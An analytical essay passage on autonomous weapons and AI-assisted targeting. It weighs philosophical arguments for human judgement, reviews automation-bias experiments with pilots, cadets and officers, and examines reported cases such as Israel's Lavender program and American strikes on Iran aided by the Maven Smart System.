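Part of the argument still holds, though. To train a model to judge attacks, developers would need past attacks that people had labelled as right or wrong, and experienced officers would disagree about many of the labels. A model trained on those labels might do well on familiar cases and badly on the boy with the rifle, for much the same reason that a rulebook would. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser had hoped their argument would hold for every possible machine. It no longer does, but it leaves a testable claim about how machines perform in unusual situations.

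Their other objection concerns motives. Even if a weapon always attacked exactly the targets a good soldier would, it would not be acting for the soldier's reasons, because it has no grasp of why a death matters. They compared the weapon to a sociopathic soldier who obeys every rule although the deaths mean nothing to him. Most people would be uneasy about sending him to war, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting others like him. If they are uneasy because he kills without any moral reason, they should be uneasy about the weapon too.

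Two things complicate the comparison. People expect a sociopath to behave badly eventually, and they find it hard to set that expectation aside when asked how they feel about an imaginary one who never will. Real soldiers also fall short of the ideal. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022) argues that a machine that cannot act for a bad reason is morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for good ones.

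The strongest reply is that a machine might get better results. Philosophical Disquisitions describes a hypothetical soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, because he is slow and misreads what he sees. A machine with no moral judgement picks the wrong target 5 per cent of the time. In 1,000 attacks, the soldier would hit 200 wrong targets and the machine 50. It would be hard to justify the 150 extra mistakes to the people attacked by saying that the soldier acted for the right reasons.

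The figures are invented, and no one has shown that any real weapon has such an advantage in a town. But Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accepted the principle that a large enough reduction in mistakes could outweigh their objection, which they described as a strong reason against autonomous weapons. So they and their critics disagree mainly about how much a soldier's motives matter, and few of the critics say that motives don't matter at all.

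### The freedom to refuse

A person can decline to fire when the orders, the rules and the equipment all indicate that she should. This matters because plans never foresee everything and commanders sometimes give criminal orders. A machine holds fire only in circumstances that somebody provided for, or that resemble its training examples in relevant ways. The United Nations report raises the concern that robots may be unable to tell legal orders from illegal ones, and cites the observation that they don't question their commanders.

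The best-known example of human restraint comes from the Cold War. Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was monitoring the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites from a bunker south of Moscow. The system signalled that the United States had launched one nuclear missile, then four more. Relations between the two countries were very bad, and Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, but Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

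Petrov had reasons to report the alarm as false. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so a warning of five made no sense to him. The satellite system was new and he did not fully trust it, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. He was far from certain, and later put his chances of being right at about even. The satellites had apparently picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds.

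Petrov's case shows that a person can reject a machine's warning by using knowledge that the machine lacks, in this instance an idea of how a nuclear war would begin. An engineer could have programmed the system to discount an attack by five missiles, but only if he had thought of it beforehand. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles and did not refuse an order to fire. His task was to report, and the people above him might also have doubted the alarm, so no one can know whether he saved the world, as admirers often say.

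People would judge Petrov's hesitation very differently if the missiles had been real. Officers who doubt alarms will sometimes doubt true ones, so a single success can't establish that doubting is a good policy. His case also involved only decision support, since the satellites provided a warning of an apparent attack to a person and did not attack anything themselves.

*We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) begins its case against autonomous weapons with a human mistake. In August 2009, Ramos was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the mountains of Khowst, Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire, but they fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers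 were wounded. Ramos immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

He concludes that machines should inform decisions to kill in close ground combat but not make them. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is less to confuse them. On a street in wartime, he argues, soldiers have to infer what people intend, which takes judgement that AI does not have.

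Ramos's experience supports only part of this. A well-trained person whose sources agreed still made the wrong judgement. No machine took part in the decision, so the episode can't show that a machine would have done worse. It isn't an example of restraint either, since nobody held back. Ramos grants that a system that combined sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome. But by his account all his sources agreed, so a system given the same sources would have had no contradiction to flag. It would have needed other information, such as a reliable record of where all the Rangers were.

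The account is much better evidence about responsibility. Ramos made the decision and said so within moments, and he was ready to answer for it even though it was a mistake. The wounded men and their families could find out who gave the order and why. Sparrow feared that this kind of accountability would disappear.

### The case for letting machines decide

The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the opposing case most fully in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He began by observing that soldiers are afraid, exhausted and sometimes vengeful, and that some commit crimes. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, which supports Arkin, says he relied mainly on a 2006 study by the US Army Surgeon General's office of troops in Iraq. The paper calls the number of war crimes that soldiers admitted to, or had seen and not reported, "staggering". Many soldiers also said they didn't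 know what counted as a war crime.

Arkin argued that a robot could do better than a soldier because it would feel no fear or anger. It would not need to protect itself, so it could take risks that nobody should ask of a soldier. A soldier who can't tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot to save his own life, whereas a robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first. A robot could also combine information from many sensors faster than a person can.

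Arkin proposed a component called an ethical governor to keep the robot within the law. Engineers would translate the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's orders into constraints. Before the robot acted, the governor would check the proposed action against these constraints and block it if it violated any of them.

He argued that such a robot need not be perfect, only better behaved than the average soldier. On this argument, a force might have a duty to use a robot that met this standard, just as some human rights groups think that forces with precision bombs ought to use them instead of cruder ones. The United Nations report concedes that robots would not act out of revenge or panic, would not rape, and could keep a record of their actions that helps investigators. *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), an article on the American Philosophical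 Association's blog, adds that anyone who wants a ban has to show that the objections outweigh these moral benefits.

Arkin's argument concerns disasters like the destruction of Iran Air Flight 655. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, on the Iranian coast. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks aircraft by radar, correctly showed that the plane was climbing, but members of the crew told their captain that it was descending towards the ship. He took it for an Iranian F-14 fighter and ordered his crew to shoot it down. All 290 people on board died. The Navy's investigators compared the system's recordings with the crew's reports and concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led crew members to misread the data.

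A machine acting on the data would not have imagined the descent, but it might still have fired. Aegis had the plane's height and course but had not identified it as an airliner, so its response would have depended on how its designers had programmed it to treat an unidentified aircraft approaching a ship in battle. The screens also showed altitude only as a number, so a frightened operator had to compare successive readings to see that the plane was climbing. Better displays might have saved the plane while leaving the decision to the crew. The captain of another American ship nearby, the USS Sides, had concluded that the aircraft was no threat.

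A weakness in Arkin's argument is that the governor can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only if the robot recognises that he is surrendering. Recognition is the step that fails most often in crowded places. In 2013, Heyns doubted that sensors and software were capable of it. Both have improved greatly since then, but people also change their behaviour to survive or to deceive.

The other weakness is that a robot, though it feels no anger itself, will carry out the orders of an angry commander. If he tells it to treat every man in a district as a fighter, only the engineers' constraints can prevent it from obeying, and his own side can rewrite those. Soldiers often obey criminal orders too, but he would have to persuade many of them, and some might refuse or report him.

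Asaro replied instead that operating weapons from a distance already removes much of the fear that leads soldiers to shoot too soon, without anyone automating the decision. And if a machine recognises targets better than people do, an officer can use its advice and keep the power to refuse. This arrangement is attractive because an officer who may only approve or reject the machine's proposals can prevent wrongful attacks but can't add any. Suppose the imaginary machine proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrong. If the officer rejects 20 of those 50, and also rejects 60 sound attacks by mistake, 30 wrongful attacks remain and the force misses 60 real targets.

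So a poor reviewer with a veto can still protect civilians if she rejects some wrongful strikes and the developers don't lower the machine's standards because she is there. This doesn't apply to the crew of the Vincennes, who could start an attack as well as stop one. A reviewer also delays strikes and makes the force miss targets, some of which may be rockets that will kill civilians elsewhere. Sparrow predicted that forces would find these drawbacks too great. An enemy can also jam the radio link between the reviewer and the weapon.

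### Which arguments depend on machine error

People often list these arguments together as reasons for human control, but better machines would affect them very differently, and so would replacing autonomous weapons with software that only recommends targets.

| Reason for human judgement | If machines made far fewer errors | Where software only recommends targets |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody must be able to answer for a death | Weaker, since fewer deaths would raise the question | Applies: an officer may get the blame for an error that she could not have found |
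| Somebody should consider each killing | Unchanged | Applies if she approves without time to think |
| Moral judgement does not reduce to rules | Fails if the machines also handle unfamiliar cases well | Applies as far as she follows the software's ranking |
| Killing requires a moral reason | Unchanged, but easier to outweigh | Applies if her only reason is that the software recommended it |
| People catch false alarms | Mostly fails | Applies directly, as it did to Petrov |
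| People can refuse a criminal order | Unchanged | Applies if she has the authority and the information to refuse |

Arkin's argument depends more than any of these on how often machines err. It succeeds if machines obey the law better than soldiers do, and is weak if they don't. The argument that a person can refuse criminal orders depends least on error rates, because a more accurate weapon would still carry out a criminal order, and would carry out a massacre more thoroughly.

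Sparrow saw in 2007 that most of the objections might still apply to decision support, even though a person approves every attack. He described a fighter pilot whose computer interprets the radar and marks other aircraft on a screen as friend or foe. The pilot's decision depends on decisions the computer has already made, and Sparrow asked whether the pilot could fairly be blamed if those were wrong. An officer approving the attack on the warehouse is in the same situation, and her name is also on the form. A force could close the responsibility gap on paper by holding her accountable for errors she had no means to detect. That would be unfair to her, and the family's relatives would learn little from it.

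Asaro thought a human decision necessary but not sufficient. The person making it must also have enough time, suitable training and good information, and must be accountable for the result. Without these, somebody who presses a button to authorise targets from a list "may be no better than an automaton", and he considered it irresponsible to design a system that puts people in that position. By his standard, an officer who approves the warehouse as a target after twenty seconds has not given the people inside the consideration they are owed. If she approves it because the score was 0.9, she is not acting on a moral reason of her own either.

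## How well do people check a machine's recommendations?

An officer who has time and information may still fail to notice that the software is wrong. Psychologists have measured how often this happens by giving people a task and an adviser that is sometimes wrong, then counting how often they follow its bad advice. They divide automation bias into two kinds of mistake. A person makes an error of omission when she misses something because the machine gave no alert, as when the software doesn't flag a family next to a warehouse and the officer doesn't look. She makes an error of commission when she follows a wrong recommendation against other evidence, as when the software labels a bakery a depot and the officer approves the strike with bread vans in plain view.

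People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a machine's good advice in favour of their own worse judgement, which researchers call algorithm aversion. The crew of the Vincennes did something like this when they reported a descent that their system's data contradicted.

### Students and pilots with an imperfect aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people in a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended what to do. According to Aviation Today (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, and half had the computer. It was very reliable but not perfect. The students without the computer did better. Those who had it missed events it failed to announce, and followed its instructions when their instruments showed it was wrong.

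The participants were students in a basic simulator, and the aid was much simpler than anything in use today. But the test was easier than reviewing a target in one respect, because the students could find the correct answer at any time by looking at their instruments. An officer checking the warehouse has no instrument that shows whether it is a depot.

In another flight experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews missed unannounced events and followed wrong directions as often as people working alone. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow wrong directions, but no less likely to miss events.

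Professional pilots make these errors too. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with electronic displays and tried to make some of them feel more accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of that attempt, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. But careful pilots may simply be more likely both to feel accountable and to check, so the result doesn't show that putting an officer's name on the form will make her check more.

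### Random advice on whether to strike

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) gave people worthless advice from a robot about simulated drone strikes. The experimenters first reminded participants that mistakes could kill children, and the robot described itself as fallible. In each of 12 rounds, participants saw eight grey images of places for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with a civilian one. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and had to remember which symbol it had carried. They answered and rated their confidence, heard the robot's opinion, answered again, and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot disagreed with their first answer in half the rounds, chosen at random.

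In the first experiment, people at a university met a humanoid robot in person or as a projection. The second took place online and used three virtual robots, ranging from a talking humanoid to a machine that showed its opinion as text.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed after the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
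| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw that went against the first answer after the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, people in the second experiment did worse than chance, which would have made them right half the time because there were only two possible answers. Someone who is right 65 per cent of the time is also right in about 65 per cent of her disagreements with a random adviser, so if she gives way she usually swaps a correct answer for a wrong one. Over all 12 rounds, the loss of accuracy was about half as large as the loss shown in the table, because the robot agreed with people in the other rounds and they then almost always kept their answers.

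The robot's appearance made little difference. People gave way in 65 per cent of disagreements with the machine that showed text, and in 68 or 69 per cent with the two that talked. Their own confidence mattered more. In the first experiment, those who did not give way had rated their confidence at 66 out of 100 on average, and those who did at 49.

It isn't obvious that these people reasoned badly. Suppose a person is right with probability *p* and her adviser with probability *q*, and that their errors are independent. When they disagree about a question with two possible answers, the chance that she is right is

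*p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*].

She should switch whenever the adviser is more accurate than she is. If she is right 65 per cent of the time and the adviser 80 per cent, the formula gives a 32 per cent chance that her own answer is right. If the adviser is guessing, that chance is 65 per cent, and she should keep her answer. In the second experiment, people rated the robot's ability at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. Given that belief, it made sense to give way, but they were wrong about the robot's ability.

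Holbrook and colleagues suggest that people could have inferred from the constant disagreement that the robot was faulty, but that would have been difficult in 12 rounds. A robot that was right 80 per cent of the time would have agreed with them in about seven rounds, and the random one agreed in six. Also, nobody told them which answers had been correct. An officer who never learns what was in the buildings she approved has much the same difficulty in judging a machine, however many she has approved.

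The experimenters say that their task does not resemble real military procedures. Participants had a fading memory of a symbol and could not look at it again. The result is therefore good evidence of what people do when they are unsure and cannot check, as when an officer has only an address and a score. It is weaker evidence of what people do when they can check by watching the video.

### Identifying aircraft in ten seconds

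*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a much larger experiment, in which people could at least see what they were judging. It surveyed roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an adversary's. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. In most of these rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and respondents could change their answer. The experimenters described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested and trained or still in testing.

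Respondents switched in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This rate looks much lower than in the drone experiments because it includes the rounds in which the adviser agreed with them. Random advice contradicts people about half the time, so they probably switched in about 45 per cent of disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn were mainly interested in what people already knew about AI. They expected complete beginners to distrust it, people with a little knowledge to trust it too much, and knowledgeable people to fall in between. The predicted rate of switching answers after AI advice did rise from 20 per cent among those with the least background to 25 per cent, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. But very few people were at the upper end. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index from 0 to 1, and only 25 people answered both factual questions about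 AI correctly. The rate also includes switches to the right answer, so a lower rate isn't necessarily better.

A bigger problem is that most respondents could hardly do the task, so they had little to lose by taking advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have given them 2.5.

### Cadets and senior officers

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to settle the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. About half of that advice was correct. In the rounds where it was wrong, the rates were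 8.3 and 18.2 per cent after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

This is the most encouraging result for the armed forces. It is also what one would expect, since the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 per cent. The adjustment should remove some of that difference, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The groups also differed in that the cadets were all at an American academy, whereas the civilians came from nine countries and had answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues think military education is the likely explanation, but acknowledge they can't prove it.

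The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and concludes that the cadets were no better at accepting good advice. This figure is hard to interpret because it appears to include everyone who received correct advice and kept their answer, even if that answer already agreed with the advice. The totals match the number of easy rounds with AI advice. If so, much of this "aversion" was people keeping answers that were already correct.

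Advice can also change value judgements, which have no correct answer to check against. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. They then faced a dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to save the civilians to the reverse. The assistant recommended minimising total deaths, which in this scenario meant sacrificing the civilians. Thirty cadets changed their answers, 49 per cent of those with the robot and 48 per cent of those with the person. When the assistant then recommended protecting civilians, 28 of the 30 changed again, and 16 of them returned to their original answers.

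Every cadet received advice, so nobody knows how many would have changed their minds simply because they were asked twice. It is also often reasonable to change one's mind after hearing an argument. But these cadets had worked with the assistant for months, and many shifted toward whatever it had last recommended. An officer may weigh the rockets against the family differently depending on which the software puts at the top of the screen.

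Surveys of trust give a different impression. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed nearly 100 senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, a study he describes in *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026). Each officer read nine scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war. Lushenko randomly varied nine features, including the technology's purpose, precision, autonomy and regulator, and the number of civilian deaths. The officers then rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

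The officers surveyed in Lushenko's *Trust but verify* (2024) trusted AI more when it gathered intelligence than when it carried out strikes, and more when a person kept some control. Their average trust was 0.59 for the least precise systems and 0.70 for the most precise. International regulation also raised trust. One officer wanted more than 95 per cent accuracy from any strike system without a person to hold accountable. Lushenko describes the officers as sceptical, although their average trust was above the middle of the scale at every level of precision. Nearly 500 officer cadets who took the same survey were more trusting, and more willing to accept inaccurate systems that helped the mission.

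The officers were a convenience sample, so they can't represent American officers in general. The scenarios also told them how precise the system was and how many civilians had died, and they sensibly based their trust on that. An officer reviewing the warehouse strike has to decide before she knows either. Distrusting the system may not stop her from approving a strike that endangers the people in the bakery. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warns that officers can approve technologies they don't trust.

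### Why people with a machine can do worse than the machine

Most of these experiments test whether bad advice makes people perform worse. A force deciding how to organise its reviews also wants to know whether a person and a machine together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, in fields such as medicine and the detection of fake reviews. It used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average scores divided by how much scores vary between people. As a rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

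People with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The loss was slightly larger (−0.27) on tasks where people chose between fixed options. When they created something, such as a text or an image, there was a gain (0.19), but it could have been due to chance.

A choice between fixed options is much like approving or rejecting a target, so it matters why those tasks do badly. In nearly all the experiments, the machine gave a complete answer and a person then made the final decision. Suppose the machine alone gets *M* answers right out of 100, and the person repairs *r* of its wrong answers and spoils *s* of its right ones. Together they get

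*M* + *r* − *s*.

A person who checks a machine's recommendations improves the result only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. When the machine is usually right, she has few errors to correct and many correct recommendations that she could wrongly change.

In one set of experiments, people made an AI's answers worse on one task and better on another. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI got 73 per cent right, people alone got 55 per cent, and people with the AI got 69 per cent, so in every 100 answers they spoiled four more than they corrected. When the task involved photographs of birds, the AI also got 73 per cent, but people got 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI, so they corrected 17 more than they spoiled. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves. Across all the experiments, people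 and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

People and machines may work together better on creative tasks than on decisions because they contribute different things. Someone can have the idea for a picture and leave the background to the software. In decision tasks, the person and the machine usually do the same job. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average gain was again too small to rule out chance.

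Nearly all of that research used older forms of AI, but newer systems give a similar result. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, in 420 papers that hardly overlap with the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (*g* = −0.35). This shortfall looks larger than before, but the confidence intervals overlap. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work themselves.

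Better AI has raised what people can achieve with its help, but there is no sign that it has made them better at catching its mistakes. If anything, checking can help less as the machine improves, because *r* cannot exceed the number of errors left to repair.

These averages don't settle whether an officer should review targets, because an accuracy score usually counts a missed depot and a bombed bakery as one error each. An officer who makes four more answers wrong than she corrects will lower the score. But if her errors leave real depots standing and her corrections keep homes from being bombed, her review may still be better under the law and by most people's ethics. In both drone experiments, people were more reluctant to abandon an answer of "civilian" than one of "enemy", which suggests that they don't treat the two mistakes alike either.

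### What moves people between accepting and rejecting

**Skill and confidence.** People resist advice when they think they know the answer. In the survey of nine countries, people who got every practice round right switched their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with more than 25 per cent for those who got none right. Skilled people have better answers to begin with and, judging by the bird photographs, a better sense of when to keep them. Confidence without skill leads to algorithm aversion.

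**Difficulty, time and workload.** In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, people switched their answers after AI advice more often, by about 3.5 percentage points. Those rounds changed both the time limit and how much of the aircraft people could see, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of time pressure. None of the experiments on the use of force varied workload separately, for instance by comparing 10 targets an hour with 100. This is a serious gap because software changes the number of targets more than anything else.

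**Stated confidence and testing.** Telling people that an adviser had been extensively tested raised switching by less than two points among the general public, but cadets switched nearly twice as often for the adviser described as well tested. Trusting that adviser more is sensible if the description is true. In the experiment it was false, because both advisers were right at random, and the cadets had no way to find out. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that showing the AI's confidence in each answer made no significant difference.

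**Explanations** had no significant effect in the 2024 analysis either. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from using AI, compared with working alone, when the AI gave explanations. The researchers call this finding exploratory because the studies with explanations may have differed in other ways. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that overly simple or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust. A fluent explanation for striking the warehouse could make people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation.

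Kahn and colleagues also cite a 2016 research review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more errors of automation bias with an aid that was constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Senior officers say they trust precise systems most, so they may check least carefully where errors are rare. Checking a reliable machine less is often reasonable, but it makes the remaining errors harder to find.

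Cadets followed human and AI advice about equally in both the aircraft task and the moral dilemma. In the nine-country survey, a well-tested human analyst influenced people slightly more than a well-tested algorithm. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be an ordinary readiness to accept a second opinion. That readiness can still do harm, because one model can produce far more opinions in a day than any analyst could.

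People may keep making a machine's errors after they stop using it. In the last of three experiments in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified items with the help of an AI that made a systematic error, then kept making the same error without its help. They also extended the error to ambiguous items. If this happens to analysts, a force can't assume that those who have worked with a model for a year will check it independently.

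### Trained staff in a war

Most of the people in these experiments were civilians or students, and nobody's life depended on their answers. The cadets' lower error rate is a reason to expect trained staff to do better than the public, but training doesn't eliminate the problem. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from a decision aid made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms.

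The cadets' 8 per cent is also closer to a best case than to a forecast. They had the evidence in front of them and a printed guide to compare it with, and they could answer the question from shapes alone, which wouldn't be enough to tell what a warehouse is used for. The ten rounds took about 12 minutes, and the cadets weren't at the end of a night shift or under pressure from a commander to clear a backlog.

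In other ways the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Their advisers were wrong about half the time, and no force would knowingly keep such a system. A targeting officer can sometimes call someone or wait for another image, which no participant could do. She may also learn over months which kinds of building the software gets wrong, if someone tells her what the strikes hit.

Lower error rates in the software don't clearly favour the reviewer, however. Suppose the software is wrong on 20 of 1,000 targets. If she follows wrong recommendations as often as the adjusted cadets did, she will approve one or two of those 20. If she gives way as often as people did in the second drone experiment, she will approve about 13. These experiments don't establish whether a real targeting cell would fall between those numbers or outside them. The calculation also excludes errors of omission, such as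 a no-strike site that the software failed to mark, because neither the drone task nor the aircraft task could measure them.

Asking the staff afterwards whether they checked a recommendation may not help much. Mosier and colleagues found that pilots describing how they had reached their decisions were liable to "remember" expected cues that had never been there. An officer could sincerely but mistakenly say that she had seen rockets on the video. Only a record of what she opened, and for how long, would show whether she had looked.

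## What happened when people approved targets proposed by AI?

In recent wars, officers have used AI output to decide on real attacks, and journalists have reconstructed parts of three cases: Israel's use of a program called Lavender in Gaza, an American strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, and an American plan to board a Chinese ship. People formally made the decisions in all three, whereas some air defences and drones select targets themselves.

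Four questions apply to each case: how long the review took, what the reviewer could see, whether the reviewer could in practice have rejected the target, and whether a slower process without AI would have caught the error. Most of the answers come from anonymous soldiers and officials.

### Lavender and the twenty-second check

On 3 April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham into how the Israeli army chose whom to bomb in Gaza. According to +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’*, the army had a program that marked suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, including junior ones, as possible targets. In the first weeks of the war it marked as many as 37,000 people, along with their homes. According to Fortune (2024), it gave people scores from 1 to 100, much as the depot classifier scores buildings.

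Abraham's sources were six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI-generated targets. They said that early in the war the army gave sweeping approval to use Lavender's lists. It did not require officers to find out why the program had chosen someone or to look at the raw intelligence. In a passage that Longreads (2024) excerpted, one officer said people often served only as a "rubber stamp", and reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was a man. The officers also said the program was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

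The Israeli military rejected much of this. In a statement reproduced in IBTimes UK's *Israeli AI Technology Used to Identify 37,000 Hamas Targets*, it called some claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its directives and of international law. It denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives, and described its software as information-management tools that help analysts gather and analyse intelligence. According to The Conversation, it also said that analysts must examine targets independently.

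The two accounts overlap more than this exchange suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) compares them and finds that both describe software that collects data for people who choose targets, like a specialised search engine. They differ over whether an analyst did any independent work on a name before it reached the team that carried out the strike. An army can have a rule that requires independent examination while officers under pressure spend twenty seconds on each name, so citing the rules doesn't refute an account of what people did.

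Nobody disputes that the army had software for collating information on suspects. The figures of 37,000 names, 20 seconds and 10 per cent are allegations by unnamed officers, and Fortune cautioned that they were unverified. The accounts of six people with first-hand experience are substantial evidence, but the 20-second figure is one officer's recollection of his or her own work, not a measured average.

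One officer spending 20 seconds on each name could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five weeks of eight-hour shifts. At half an hour per name, the army would have needed ninety officers to finish in the same time. An officer quoted in The Conversation called reviewing every target "not feasible at all". Ninety trained people are hard to find at the start of a war, but when the decision is whom to kill, finding them doesn't look impossible for a large army.

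If 10 per cent of the names were wrong, the list included about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. The officer described checking whether the target was male, which could remove the women among them but not, for example, a man who shared a militant's name. The officer could have found that mistake only by examining the raw intelligence, which nobody had required the officer to do.

Longer checks would not have changed the army's other choices. A second program called Where's Daddy? alerted the army when a marked man came home, often to his family. In an interview with Democracy Now!, Abraham described the army's bombing policy as "extremely permissive" about civilian deaths. If that is right, many civilians died in attacks where the program had identified the man correctly. Before any name appeared on the screen, officers had already made a value judgement about how many of a man's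 relatives an attack was allowed to kill.

Without Lavender, analysts would have had to read the raw intelligence to build each file by hand, so they would probably have caught some of the mistaken identities and made others of their own. The bigger difference is that most of the 37,000 people would never have been listed if humans had done the searching. The head of an Israeli intelligence unit had complained in a pseudonymous book, *The Human–Machine Team*, of a "human bottleneck" in both finding and approving targets. A shorter list would have spared many people whom the program marked wrongly, but also many real fighters whom the army wanted to find.

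### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They used the Maven Smart System, a decision-support system that the 18th Airborne Corps had refined in its exercises. By then Maven ran Claude, a language model made by the American company Anthropic, and it helped to generate and prioritise targets, according to War on the Rocks. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* says Claude analysed intelligence, ranked targets by strategic importance and assessed the results of strikes. The Pentagon had already fallen out with Anthropic but kept the model in Maven until it could find a replacement.

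Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that ran the campaign, said that AI helped staff get through vast amounts of information and that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Pentagon official said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with its operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". It is not public how many of the thousand targets Maven proposed, or how many of its proposals people rejected.

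War on the Rocks calculates that a thousand strikes in a day leave about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. That figure is the number of seconds in a day divided by a thousand, so it is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent reviewing a target. Staff can review many targets at once and can start before the war begins. If ten teams had worked round the clock for three days, each target could have had 43 minutes of one team's time.

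The real figure may still have been low. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation, whose sources said that the collapse of talks with Iran left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets.

The United States and Israel claimed to have hit 4,000 targets in the first four days of the war. Hehir (2026), who campaigns for binding rules on autonomous weapons, writes in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that this is more than in the first six months of the bombing campaign against the Islamic State group. The comparison shows how fast the war went, but not how much of the speed came from AI, because a state with fixed bases and a navy also offers far more targets than an armed group that hides among civilians.

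### The school at Minab

One of the first day's targets was Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, places it fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, the school building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

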